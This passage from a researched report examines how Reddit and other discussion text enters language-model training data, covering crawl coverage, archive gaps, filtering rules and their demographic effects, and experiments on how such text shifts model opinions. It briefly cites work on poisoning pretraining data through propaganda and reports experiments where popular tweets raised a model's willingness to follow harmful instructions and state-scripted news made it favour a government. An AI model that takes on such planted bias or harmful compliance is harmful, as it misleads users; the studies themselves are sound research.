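with α set to 1/3. A word that ranks 8th in one collection and 1,000th in the other scores (1/2 − 1/10)^(3/4), or about 0.50. One that ranks 1,000th and 8,000th scores only about 0.11, so changes among common words count for more. The measure adds up these differences and scales the total, with zero meaning identical rankings. Google's results scored 0.47 for Reddit and 0.70 for Twitter, while random samples from the same data scored about 0.30. Some of the difference on Reddit is therefore no more than chance would produce.

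Swear words, political terms such as "Trump", "Ukraine" and "republican", and the names of American football players and teams were less common in Google's results than on Reddit. Google's Twitter results had more words about health services and government offices than Twitter itself, and fewer attacks on politicians or China. A mood classifier rated Google's selection from both platforms as more positive overall. When the researchers mapped posts by meaning, Google's results had large gaps where Reddit had pornography, spam, heated politics and moderators' messages.

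*Digital Gatekeepers*, the 2025 follow-up, examined communities instead of individual posts. Google's results included 35,094 of the 336,949 subreddits active in January 2023, or about 10 percent. They also included 21,920 of 3 million hashtags from one day on Twitter, or 0.7 percent. Some of the communities are missing because they are small. A random 3.6 percent sample of posts would include a subreddit with 10 posts 31 percent of the time.

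Subreddits about games, music, comics, technology and health were also more likely to appear, while those about pornography, cryptocurrency, politics and COVID-19 were less likely to. Posts from the missing subreddits scored higher on a test for toxic language. But r/AskReddit and r/relationship_advice, where people discuss everyday life with strangers, were also much less visible than expected from their activity. On Twitter, a hashtag about Mahsa Amini, an Iranian woman who had died in suspicious circumstances days earlier, was less visible in Google's results, while one for a football video game was more visible.

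### What applies to Common Crawl

The bias towards popular posts probably applies to Common Crawl too, because its crawler ranks pages by links. Reddit's front pages link to highly voted posts, and other websites are more likely to link to a famous thread than to one with no replies. The bias could be much larger or smaller than in Google's results, though, because Google chose those pages to answer a search.

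The results about particular subreddits are less likely to apply to Common Crawl. Many pages link to r/AskReddit, so a link-based crawler might take too much of it, whereas Google showed too little. Common Crawl also has no obvious reason to avoid political arguments or swearing. Adult subreddits could still be missing, because Reddit may ask visitors to confirm their age and CCBot doesn't send cookies.

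Poudel and Weninger also raise the possibility that the bias comes from Reddit and Twitter rather than Google. The two platforms may have given Google's crawler a selective set of pages, which Google then sampled fairly. If so, Common Crawl could have received a similar selection, or a worse one.

The timing of a capture also biases the sample, in a way that has little to do with popularity. Pushshift often copied posts within minutes, before moderators could remove them, whereas Common Crawl might capture the same thread weeks later. Common Crawl's copy is therefore likely to contain fewer insults and less spam, and it lacks posts that people regretted and deleted in the meantime.

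### How complete Pushshift is

Every comparison of this kind depends on how complete Pushshift is. Researchers relied on it because it made old posts easy to search and, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), let them fetch five times as many items per request as Reddit did. In 2015 its founder, Jason Baumgartner, published a large collection that he said included "every publicly available Reddit comment".

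Reddit numbers its posts and comments in order, so Baumgartner could request every number in batches of 100. Gaffney and Matias became suspicious when they found subreddits whose comments began before their first posts, which is impossible on Reddit. They then looked for missing numbers and for comments that replied to absent items:

| Period | Missing comment numbers | Missing post numbers |
|---|---|---|
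| To February 2016 | 943,755 (0.043%) | 1,539,583 (0.65%) |
| To June 2017 | 35.8 million | 27.8 million |

By 2017 about 1 percent of the data was missing each month. *The anatomy of Reddit* questions whether every missing number represents a missing post, since Reddit may have skipped some numbers. When Gaffney and Matias gave Baumgartner a list of missing numbers to check, he found that about 15 percent of the comments and 47 percent of the posts existed. The others may have been private or never existed. However, the count for posts leaves out nearly 10 million numbers from Reddit's early years, and Gaffney and Matias found that some of those belonged to real posts.

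These gaps hardly matter for Reddit as a whole. If Pushshift lacked 1 percent of January 2023 posts, the ceiling for one crawl would fall from 0.42 to 0.41 percent. But the gaps can matter a lot for a single community. Gaffney and Matias found 1,755 subreddits missing at least 20 percent of their posts and 78 missing at least 20 percent of their comments. If a subreddit had 1,000 threads and Common Crawl held 100 of them, but Pushshift listed only 800, a researcher would calculate coverage of 12.5 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

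Baumgartner filled the gaps he could in the data up to February 2016, but older copies still circulate. Pushshift also had later failures. According to *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021), it stopped collecting comments from January 25 to 27, 2021, while r/wallstreetbets users were driving up the price of GameStop shares. The researchers recovered 322,773 comments from Reddit itself.

Gaffney and Matias consider the gaps a low risk for machine learning. Another team trained programs to recognise hateful speech and found no substantial change in performance after filling some gaps in its data. One of the three subreddits it studied had been missing 696,642 posts. The result is reassuring for developers who train models on Pushshift, but it doesn't show that the missing posts resemble the rest.

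### Posts written by machines

Some of Reddit's text is machine-written. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for such text in 51 popular subreddits from 2022 to 2024. Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a small language model to compare the probability of a text with that of slightly altered versions. Machine-written text is usually more probable than its altered versions because language models tend to produce probable wordings. The team counted only texts of at least 250 tokens that the detector rated at least 99 percent likely to be machine-written.

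Most communities had little text classified as AI-generated. The monthly peak was 1.3 percent of comments in r/politics, 6.3 percent in r/askscience and 8.5 percent in r/teenagers. About 2 percent of active users posted all of it. Lowering the classification threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubled the estimate, so the true amount could be much higher. La Cava and colleagues cite another study that classified about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts from 2022 to mid-2024 as AI-generated.

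The r/teenagers figure is doubtful. The detector flagged text there as machine-written even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and much of that text was repetitive and had no punctuation. The team attributes this to earlier text generators, but teenagers could also have produced it themselves by pasting the same phrase many times. The test did not cover short comments, which make up much of Reddit.

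In most kinds of community, machine-written comments also contained more praise, while people's comments drew more on shared experience. Machine-written and human comments from the same subreddit and month received clearly different scores in 26 of 102 comparisons, and the machine-written ones scored higher in 25 of those 26. A sample that favours popular posts could therefore include slightly too much machine-written text.

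Common Crawl's Reddit data contains less chatbot-written text than a newer collection would, because Reddit has barred its crawler since June 2024 and most of the years it covers came before ChatGPT. Developers who buy recent Reddit data get newer opinions but also more text from chatbots.

### Whether more Reddit would widen the range of voices

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a very large web dataset can still leave out many people. People with easy internet access write more of the web. Harassment drives some people off large platforms, and the smaller sites they move to have fewer incoming links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Filters can then remove more of what these people write. Each step gives dominant groups a larger share of the data, and their views become the default in a model trained on it.

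The Pew figures support the first part of this argument for age and education, but not for every group. The evidence on harassment is less direct. According to Anderson, about a third of Americans have left an online community, but people leave for many reasons. The claim about links resembles Baack's criticism of Common Crawl, and neither is backed by measurements.

Bender and colleagues used Reddit as an example of a skewed source, which is an argument against adding more of it. Graduates make up about half of Reddit's US users, assuming that a little over a third of US adults are graduates. Adding more Reddit text could make a dataset larger but narrow the range of people it represents.

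Adding Reddit comments to a dataset can raise or lower the share written by non-graduates, depending on who wrote the rest. Suppose non-graduates wrote 10 of 100 documents. Adding 100 Reddit comments, half of them by non-graduates, would raise their share from 10 to 30 percent. If non-graduates had written 60 of the first 100, the same comments would lower their share to 55 percent. The first case is probably closer to reality, because journalists, companies and universities write so much of the web, but there is no census of web authors to confirm it. Adding Reddit could easily reduce older people's share, because very few Reddit users are over 65.

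A wider mix of people also doesn't guarantee a wider mix of language. Black Americans use Reddit at about the national rate, but a survey can't show how often they write there in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. Many people change how they write when strangers are reading. Measuring dialect would require examining the posts, which neither the Pew surveys nor the Google comparisons did.

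The topics of missing Reddit threads are easier to replace than their style. A model can learn about football or divorce from news articles and advice columns without training on r/relationship_advice. But those articles rarely have the informal style of a thread in which one person asks for help and others disagree, joke or describe their own divorce. If a lawyer writes a formal article at work and a sarcastic comment at night, removing the comment leaves the dataset's demographics unchanged but loses an example of how people argue.

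## What training datasets discard, keep and add

Dataset builders discard most of what Common Crawl captures, and their rules tend to remove short and informal writing disproportionately. Some builders also add discussion text from other sources, so a dataset can contain much more or much less of this text than the archive does.

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an open dataset that began as 175.1 terabytes of Common Crawl data. They cut this to 27.7 terabytes by filtering pages by language and deleting repeated paragraphs, before applying any quality rules. Much of the discarded text was in languages other than English.

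### One thread in the pipeline

According to *FLUX* (2026), most pipelines for Common Crawl extract the text from each page's HTML, remove noise with simple rules, and then use a trained classifier to remove text that is clean but has little content.

Suppose Common Crawl has captured a short thread from the gardening forum, and a builder applies the rules Google used for C4. These include two rules about single lines:

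| Line in the thread | Result |
|---|---|
| My squash has lots of flowers but no fruit. Is it the heat? | Kept |
| same here, third year running | Removed: no closing punctuation |
| Check the sex of the flowers. Male ones have thin stems. | Kept |
| Thanks! | Removed: fewer than three words |
| mine did that til i planted borage next to em | Removed: no closing punctuation |
| Pollinate them by hand in the morning. A small brush works. | Kept |

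Before these rules apply, an extraction program separates the main text from menus, advertisements and footers. Replies are the main text on a forum, but the program may treat comments below a news article as clutter. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comments on 3.4 percent of pages sampled from a December 2025 crawl. About 72 percent of their test comments remained after extraction, but only 7.2 percent of pages with ordinary comments then passed the later filters.

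Many pipelines next use a program to estimate the probability that a page is in English. C4 required at least 99 percent, and Dolma at least 50 percent. The squash thread would probably pass either test. A thread whose members switch between English and Tagalog might fail because the program usually scores the page as a whole, and its English replies would then be discarded too.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Language detectors gave the lowest scores to pages from Asia, even after Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic and length. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages did mix languages, but on others the detectors mistook English text for another language, for instance where it contained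 names of people, places or products.

Removing duplicates does less harm. If the crawler captured the same Reddit thread from www.reddit.com and old.reddit.com, deleting one copy loses nothing. But the software behind Dolma also deleted repeated paragraphs, about 70 percent of all paragraphs, most of them headers and menus. A reply that consists only of "Thanks!" appears on many pages, so the software could delete it too.

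C4's line rules remove half of the squash thread. The three remaining lines have two sentences each, just enough to keep the page, because C4 also drops pages with fewer than five sentences. The thread now looks like a tidy exchange between people who use punctuation, without the comments from the gardener who had the same problem and the one who solved it with borage.

Soldaini and colleagues found that small test models did better when trained only on paragraphs that ended in punctuation than when trained on unfiltered text. They therefore adopted this filter for Dolma, although it marked 22.7 percent of all characters for removal.

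C4 leaves out every page that contains any word on a blocklist of sexual and offensive words. The list includes "sex", which appears in the squash thread's advice about flowers, so C4 leaves out the whole thread, including replies from people who used no blocked words.

### Whose text C4's blocklist removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 built with and without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the rest.

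Removing every page that contains a listed word excludes long discussions more often than short ones, because each additional comment is another chance for a listed word to appear. If one comment in 100 contains a listed word, a page with 10 comments has a 90 percent chance of passing the filter, and a page with 200 comments has a 13 percent chance.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each document with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. It calculates how likely a text is to be in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or another variety. They assigned each document to the most likely one:

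| Most likely variety of English | Documents the blocklist removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Much of the removed text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 percent belonged to groups that were largely sexual, and other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms Dodge and colleagues checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to occur in removed documents. They read 50 of these documents and found that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

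The blocklist can't be the main reason C4 has so little African American English, though. If 0.07 percent of the finished dataset is in that dialect and the list removed 42 percent of such documents, the share without the list would have been about 0.11 percent. Most of the shortage therefore comes from what people publish on web pages, what the crawler fetches or what C4's other rules discard. The dialect model may also exaggerate the shortage, because it was trained on tweets and could easily classify formal prose by a Black author as White-aligned.

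Dodge and colleagues advised builders not to use blocklists. Dropping the list would bring back the squash thread and many others but would do little for dialects that are already rare in the captured text.

### Filters that learn from examples

Other filters compare pages with examples of good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell chosen texts apart from random Common Crawl pages, and used its scores to select pages that resembled the chosen texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a copy of this filter. Their examples of good writing came from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

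Gururangan and colleagues then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The articles are similar in kind but come from very different places, so the team could compare the scores with local statistics. Articles scored higher if they came from schools that were large, urban and in areas with expensive homes and many graduates. Each effect is modest, but they add up. One school might have 2,000 students in a fully urban county, in an area where 60 percent of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Another might have 500 students in a fully rural county, in an area where 20 percent of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. By the study's estimates, the first school's articles would score about 13 percentage points higher on average.

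School and local statistics, including a school's location and its area's wealth, together explained only 14 percent of the variation in schools' average scores. Topic and style also affected scores. Among opinion articles, those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and each doubling in length added 9 points. Forum threads often use "I" and "you", so they would probably lose points too, although length might make up for this in long threads.

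The scores also had little to do with accuracy. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored about as high as articles from reliable ones. The filter measured how much a text resembled published prose, and false news stories resemble it quite closely.

Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all their filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages. A set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, for example, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many came from shops. Among individuals, people in less prestigious occupations lost slightly more pages.

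In these studies, the choice of example texts affected what the filters favoured. Filters trained on Wikipedia favoured research, film and music, while those trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia linked to favoured news sites. The studies can't show how filters treat forum threads, because one scored student newspapers and the other scored pages from websites with a named owner.

### Reddit votes as a measure of quality

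Reddit influenced training datasets even when they contained no Reddit comments. In 2019, OpenAI needed a large set of readable web pages for GPT-2, the model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced. It chose pages by Reddit score and called the resulting dataset WebText. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes the method:

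1. Collect the links in all Reddit posts up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3.
2. Download each linked page once.
3. Leave out Wikipedia, which OpenAI already had as a separate dataset.
4. Remove pages in other languages and near-copies.

Since posts start at 1, a link needed only two more upvotes than downvotes from other users. Still, most posts never get that far.

OpenAI didn't release WebText, so other researchers rebuilt it as OpenWebText. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of its domains supplied 75 percent of its documents. The most common domains were those of the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. The dataset includes the news stories that Reddit users linked to, but not their comments about them.

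EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, extended the collection in *OpenWebText2* to links that Reddit users had posted from 2005 to April 2020. The group then trained a classifier on the linked pages and used it to choose the Common Crawl portion of the Pile, an open dataset of English text from 22 sources. That portion was 227 GiB and had a weight of 18 percent in the final dataset, according to *The Pile* (2021). A page with no link from Reddit could be included, but it had a better chance if it resembled pages that Reddit users had voted for.

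Lucy and colleagues tested a filter of this type. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth of all pages, 43 percent of game developers' pages and 35 percent of data scientists' pages remained. When they removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, they lost 31 percent of home inspectors' pages. The topics that scored well look a lot like the interests of Reddit's early users. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 figures showing that 71 percent of Reddit's users were men and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29, so the people whose votes trained this filter were a narrower group than Reddit's users today.

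OpenAI also trained GPT-3 directly on such pages. An expanded version of WebText made up 22 percent of the model's training mix, according to Dodge and colleagues. Reddit users therefore helped choose much of what GPT-3 learned from, though they did not necessarily write it.

### What newer filters do to discussions

Two newer filters have become common in open datasets. The FineWeb-Edu classifier predicts how educational a page is, and was trained on ratings from Llama-3-70B, a language model. The second filter comes from DCLM, a project for comparing ways of filtering Common Crawl. That filter's examples of good text are mostly conversations with GPT-4. Reddit still helps to define quality, this time through its users' own writing, because the examples also include posts from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people explain difficult subjects simply.

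Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages by topic and format to see what these filters keep. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, which filtering rules and duplicate removal reduced to 200 billion. They had a large language model label sample pages, then trained small classifiers to label the rest. The table shows percentages of tokens. The first row covers Reddit, other discussion forums and pages that consist mostly of comments, and the second covers sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange.

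| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Discussion pages are thus fairly common in cleaned web text, even though each crawl holds very few Reddit threads. Thousands of smaller forums and comment sections supply most of these pages. The true share of discussion is probably a little higher than the table shows, because each page has only one label, so a long article with a few comments counts as an article.

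FineWeb-Edu's filter halves the share of text from comment sections and forums, while DCLM's raises it by half. Both still discard most of that text, because Wettig and colleagues selected only about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens with each filter. Based on the shares in the table, FineWeb-Edu's filter kept 8 percent of the comment and forum text, and DCLM's kept 22 percent.

The filters also keep different topics. FineWeb-Edu's filter, which favors educational pages, cut pages about family, friends and relationships from 4.8 to 1.3 percent of the text, and entertainment from 8.1 to 1.6 percent. DCLM's filter hardly changed the share about family, friends and relationships, and slightly raised the share about entertainment.

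DCLM's filter seems to pick particular pages within each format. Wettig and colleagues trained models on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as the pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM filter. These models achieved 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks, but only 35 percent of DCLM's. The rest of the gain depends on which pages the filter selects. DCLM's filter may favor threads that read like good explanations over threads full of jokes, but this is a guess, because Wettig and colleagues did not measure slang or dialect.

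Simple rules are still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose makers began with 104 crawls from 2013 to late 2024. They removed documents that were very short, very long or repetitive, and those with too few letters and numbers. None of these rules screens for offensive words. The makers also dropped sentences with many capitalised words, which would exclude some of what angry commenters write. They report removing 8.0 percent with the length rules and 24.6 percent with quality classifiers.

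*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which contains only public domain and openly licensed text, cut its Common Crawl portion from 51.1 million documents to 6.9 million. The average document size rose from about 5 to 8.5 kilobytes, so the filters removed mainly shorter documents, likely including short forum threads.

Developers now seem to doubt the value of strict filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested a widely used set of rules on the technical web text in its final training mix. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens, about 1.8 trillion in all, because lines of code and formulas don't look like ordinary prose. Beam's developers set separate rules for different kinds of text. Forum replies don't look like ordinary prose either, and might also benefit from their own rules.

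*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on filtered datasets with models trained on the whole unfiltered collection. Filtering helped smaller models and shorter training runs, but large enough models with enough training did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. If that holds for the largest models, their developers have less reason to discard informal writing. The finding doesn't show that developers have changed their filters.

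### What happens when builders reweight the web

Once pages have labels, a dataset builder can choose how much of each kind to include. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models, each on a different mix, and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation.

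The results don't suggest that models need more comments. For both benchmarks together, the predicted mix lowered comment sections and forums from 8.3 to 6.2 percent, but raised question-and-answer forums from 0.8 to 2.8 percent. The two benchmarks called for different text:

| Format | Original share | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag | Best mix for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
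| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |

Wettig and colleagues then trained larger models, with about 1.4 billion parameters, on 29 billion tokens each. Training on text in its original proportions gave an average score of 51.6 percent on nine benchmarks. Changing the proportions of topics and formats raised the average to 54.6 percent, slightly above the 54.2 percent from FineWeb-Edu's filter alone. Combining the filter with the new proportions raised it to 56.2 percent.

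These gains came from many changes at once, including a rise in science and technology pages from 4.1 to 25.5 percent of the text, so they don't show what comments contribute. The benchmarks also measure correct answers to multiple-choice questions, so a builder who follows them has no reason to keep a heated thread about rent control, even if it contains opinions that appear nowhere else. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not apply to larger models.

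### Discussion text from other sources

Dataset builders can also get Reddit text from sources other than Common Crawl. Soldaini and colleagues added Reddit text from Pushshift to Dolma, covering 2005 to March 2023. They report 377 million documents and 89 billion tokens for this portion in their summary, but 80 billion tokens later in the paper. By the larger figure, it makes up 2.9 percent of Dolma's 3.06 trillion tokens, compared with 81 percent from Common Crawl.

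By a rough calculation, the crawler could have provided only a small fraction of this. Dolma used 25 crawls. If each held 150,000 Reddit threads from one host, with no thread repeated and 2,000 tokens in each, the total would be 7.5 billion tokens. That is a twelfth of what Dolma took from Pushshift, and the filters would have removed much of it.

Dolma contains only part of Reddit. Its Reddit documents average about 190 words, far longer than a typical comment, so its builders must have dropped most short replies or joined several into one document. A dataset can therefore contain a lot of Reddit text but few short replies.

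Stack Exchange is another common addition, because its users' posts have an open licence and are available in bulk. The Common Pile includes about 21.9 billion tokens from Stack Exchange and 1.8 billion from chat rooms about the Ubuntu operating system. These are real conversations, but most concern technical problems, so they can't replace subreddits about families or politics.

Separate Reddit portions seem to have become less important in open datasets. Wettig and colleagues write that early datasets combined sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and books, but that the demand for trillions of tokens made web crawls the main source. FineWeb and DCLM's dataset come entirely from Common Crawl. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of them from the web. The mix combines DCLM's dataset, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of computer code and a collection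 of mathematical and scientific text, with no separate Reddit portion.

The OPEN-1B model's training data may still have included arguments. If DCLM's dataset and FineWeb-Edu contain comment sections and forums in the proportions Wettig and colleagues found, the mix would include between 16 and 45 billion tokens of such text. The range is wide because the two filters treat comments very differently. Little of this text is likely to come from Reddit.

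Some dataset builders also have language models rewrite web pages. The second version of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset has 609 billion tokens of high-quality web text and 1.2 trillion tokens of machine-written text based on such pages. Rewriting can preserve the facts in a thread, but it is much less likely to preserve its writers' spelling, slang and jokes.

Developers can also get text from companies. Beam combines part of Common Crawl with crawls from other providers, and started with 245 billion raw pages. Google and OpenAI have licences for Reddit's content, but neither publishes how many Reddit tokens it trains on. Their models may have learned from far more Reddit text than any open dataset holds, including threads written since June 2024.

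A model's training text may therefore include discussions that Common Crawl lacks. Anyone can check an open model's list of sources and search its dataset, but the leading laboratories usually publish no such list. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training text, not even its size. In October 2026, Hall said only that the large developers had "seemingly" moved on to their own crawlers. How much Reddit text their models have learned from remains unknown outside the companies.

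## Whether discussion text changes what a model says

Further training on Reddit posts, tweets or news articles can change how a model answers opinion questions, sometimes after only a few thousand documents. But the gap in Common Crawl affects how much discussion is in the pretraining text, and most experiments have instead varied the text's politics or quality. Nobody appears to have measured how a model's answers to these questions change when its pretraining text includes Reddit, leaves it out or samples it as the crawler does. Comparing a finished model's answers with survey responses can show which people's answers they resemble, but not which part of the training caused the resemblance.

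### Training on partisan Reddit posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three contained news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The other three contained posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political subreddits, taken from Pushshift. Each Reddit collection had 800,000 to 950,000 posts, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens. The team first removed posts that a classifier rated as hateful, so any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing.

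The team measured each model's position with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." It scores economic views from left to right and social views from liberal to conservative, both between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences rather than writing replies, so the team left a gap where a person would write "agree" or "disagree" and compared the probabilities the model gave to such words.

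Training on the left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, across the centre of the scale. Most other shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news, and its economic score by 0.90, compared with 0.61. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme. The scores are rough. Critics find the questionnaire's statements vague and its scoring unclear, and the models' answers varied somewhat with the wording.

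Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The table shows their scores out of 100:

| Extra pretraining text | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 88.8 |
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
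| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.0 |

The left-leaning versions were better at spotting hatred of most minorities. They were also stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media than from left-leaning media, while the right-leaning versions were stricter with left-leaning media. One exception to the pattern was the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts, which was the worst of the four at spotting hatred of men, although Feng and colleagues describe right-leaning models as generally better at this. They give margins of 0.2 to 0.7 points for the overall scores but none for individual groups, so some of the one-point differences could be chance.

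Combining the partisan models raised the misinformation detection score to 90.9, higher than any single model's. This may mean that a range of views helps, but combining models often improves accuracy even when their training is similar.

The three Reddit collections were of similar size, so the experiment shows how the politics of added posts can affect a model but doesn't test the effect of their amount. If the threads missing from Common Crawl have the same political balance as the text a model already learns from, adding them might not change the model's score. The result bears more directly on Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's suggestion that blocking could leave a more partisan web behind.

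### Leaving out a kind of source

Researchers can measure what discussion text contributes by training one model with it and another without it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues did this with the Pile in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They sorted its sources into nine groups and trained nine models from scratch, leaving a different group out of each. They then trained each model further to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets.

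The "Social" group contained posts from the technology forum Hacker News, chat logs, the Enron company's emails, subtitles and European Parliament proceedings, but no Reddit comments. Removing this group, about 1 percent of the total text, raised the average score by 0.4 percent. Removing the Common Crawl portion lowered it by 4.8 percent, and removing books by 2.7 percent.

Scores on common-sense questions fell by 3.5 percent when the team removed the "Social" group, but this is weak evidence that conversation helps. Scores fell after every removal, including by 5.8 percent when the team left out computer code and mathematics. With only one model per removal, chance could also explain differences of this size. The experiment varied the amount of discussion, but the discussion text was a small, odd mixture with little everyday argument. The test questions also had correct answers, so the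 scores can't show whether a model is missing opinions.

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 for toxic language. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The models that recognised it best were trained on text from which the team had removed the least toxic pages. A dataset without heated threads might therefore produce a politer model that is worse at moderating a forum.

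The age of the text matters too. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained them for tasks such as inferring people's political affiliation from their tweets. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test, even when the task examples came from the same year as the test. Common Crawl's Reddit threads stop in June 2024, so models that rely on them may gradually get worse at understanding new threads. The decline will probably be smaller than in this experiment, where all the pretraining text was old.

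*DataDecide* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of Reddit text. It compares 25 recipes for pretraining data using models of up to 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Two of the recipes are versions of the Dolma dataset, one with its Reddit portion and one without. However, the study was designed to predict which recipes will do best on benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether leaving out Reddit changes a model's opinions. The trained models are public, so other researchers can run new tests on them without training their own.

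Style is easier to measure than opinion. *Paloma* (2023) tests how well models predict text from hundreds of sources, including the 100 most popular subreddits. It uses perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Models pretrained only on Common Crawl text predicted some kinds of writing much worse than others, which suggests that adding other sources helps.

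Perplexity also depends on how a text is formatted, so a high perplexity for a subreddit doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn its slang. One model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another with overlapping content.

### Small amounts of text at the end of training

Common Crawl's Reddit threads are probably more popular than average, and popularity may itself affect what a model learns. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot*", continued the pretraining of four models on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets. One version of each model received tweets of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, replies and shares. Another received tweets of over 100 tokens with none. All then had a short course of training on instructions. These are the results for Llama 3, the largest of the four:

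| Test | Original model | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using facts in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality questionnaire | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

Even the long, ignored tweets made the model worse on all four tests, so the popularity of the tweets explains only part of the damage. The personality scores are also erratic: a half-and-half mixture of the two kinds of tweet gave a psychopathy score of 29.4, lower than either kind gave alone. Popular and ignored tweets also differed in length, although Xing and colleagues found that popularity predicted harm better. The result is a reason to check how a sample biased toward popular posts affects a model, but it may not apply to long Reddit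 threads, which are not much like viral tweets.

Reddit comments often express a reaction without stating the belief behind it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested whether models pick up such beliefs. Six models shifted 14 to 23 points towards those beliefs on 60 test items outside the range covered in training. Leaving out items that closely resembled the training examples changed the results by only about 2 points. In a real thread, however, other people usually react the opposite way, so the effects could partly cancel out.

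News articles can have a similar effect. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 on Chinese articles scripted by the state, other state-controlled news or random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction.

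These experiments probably exaggerate the effect the same text would have in ordinary pretraining, because the text came at the end of training with little or nothing else alongside it. In Dolma, Xing and colleagues' 1.2 million tokens would be one part in 2.5 million, and millions of other documents would follow them.

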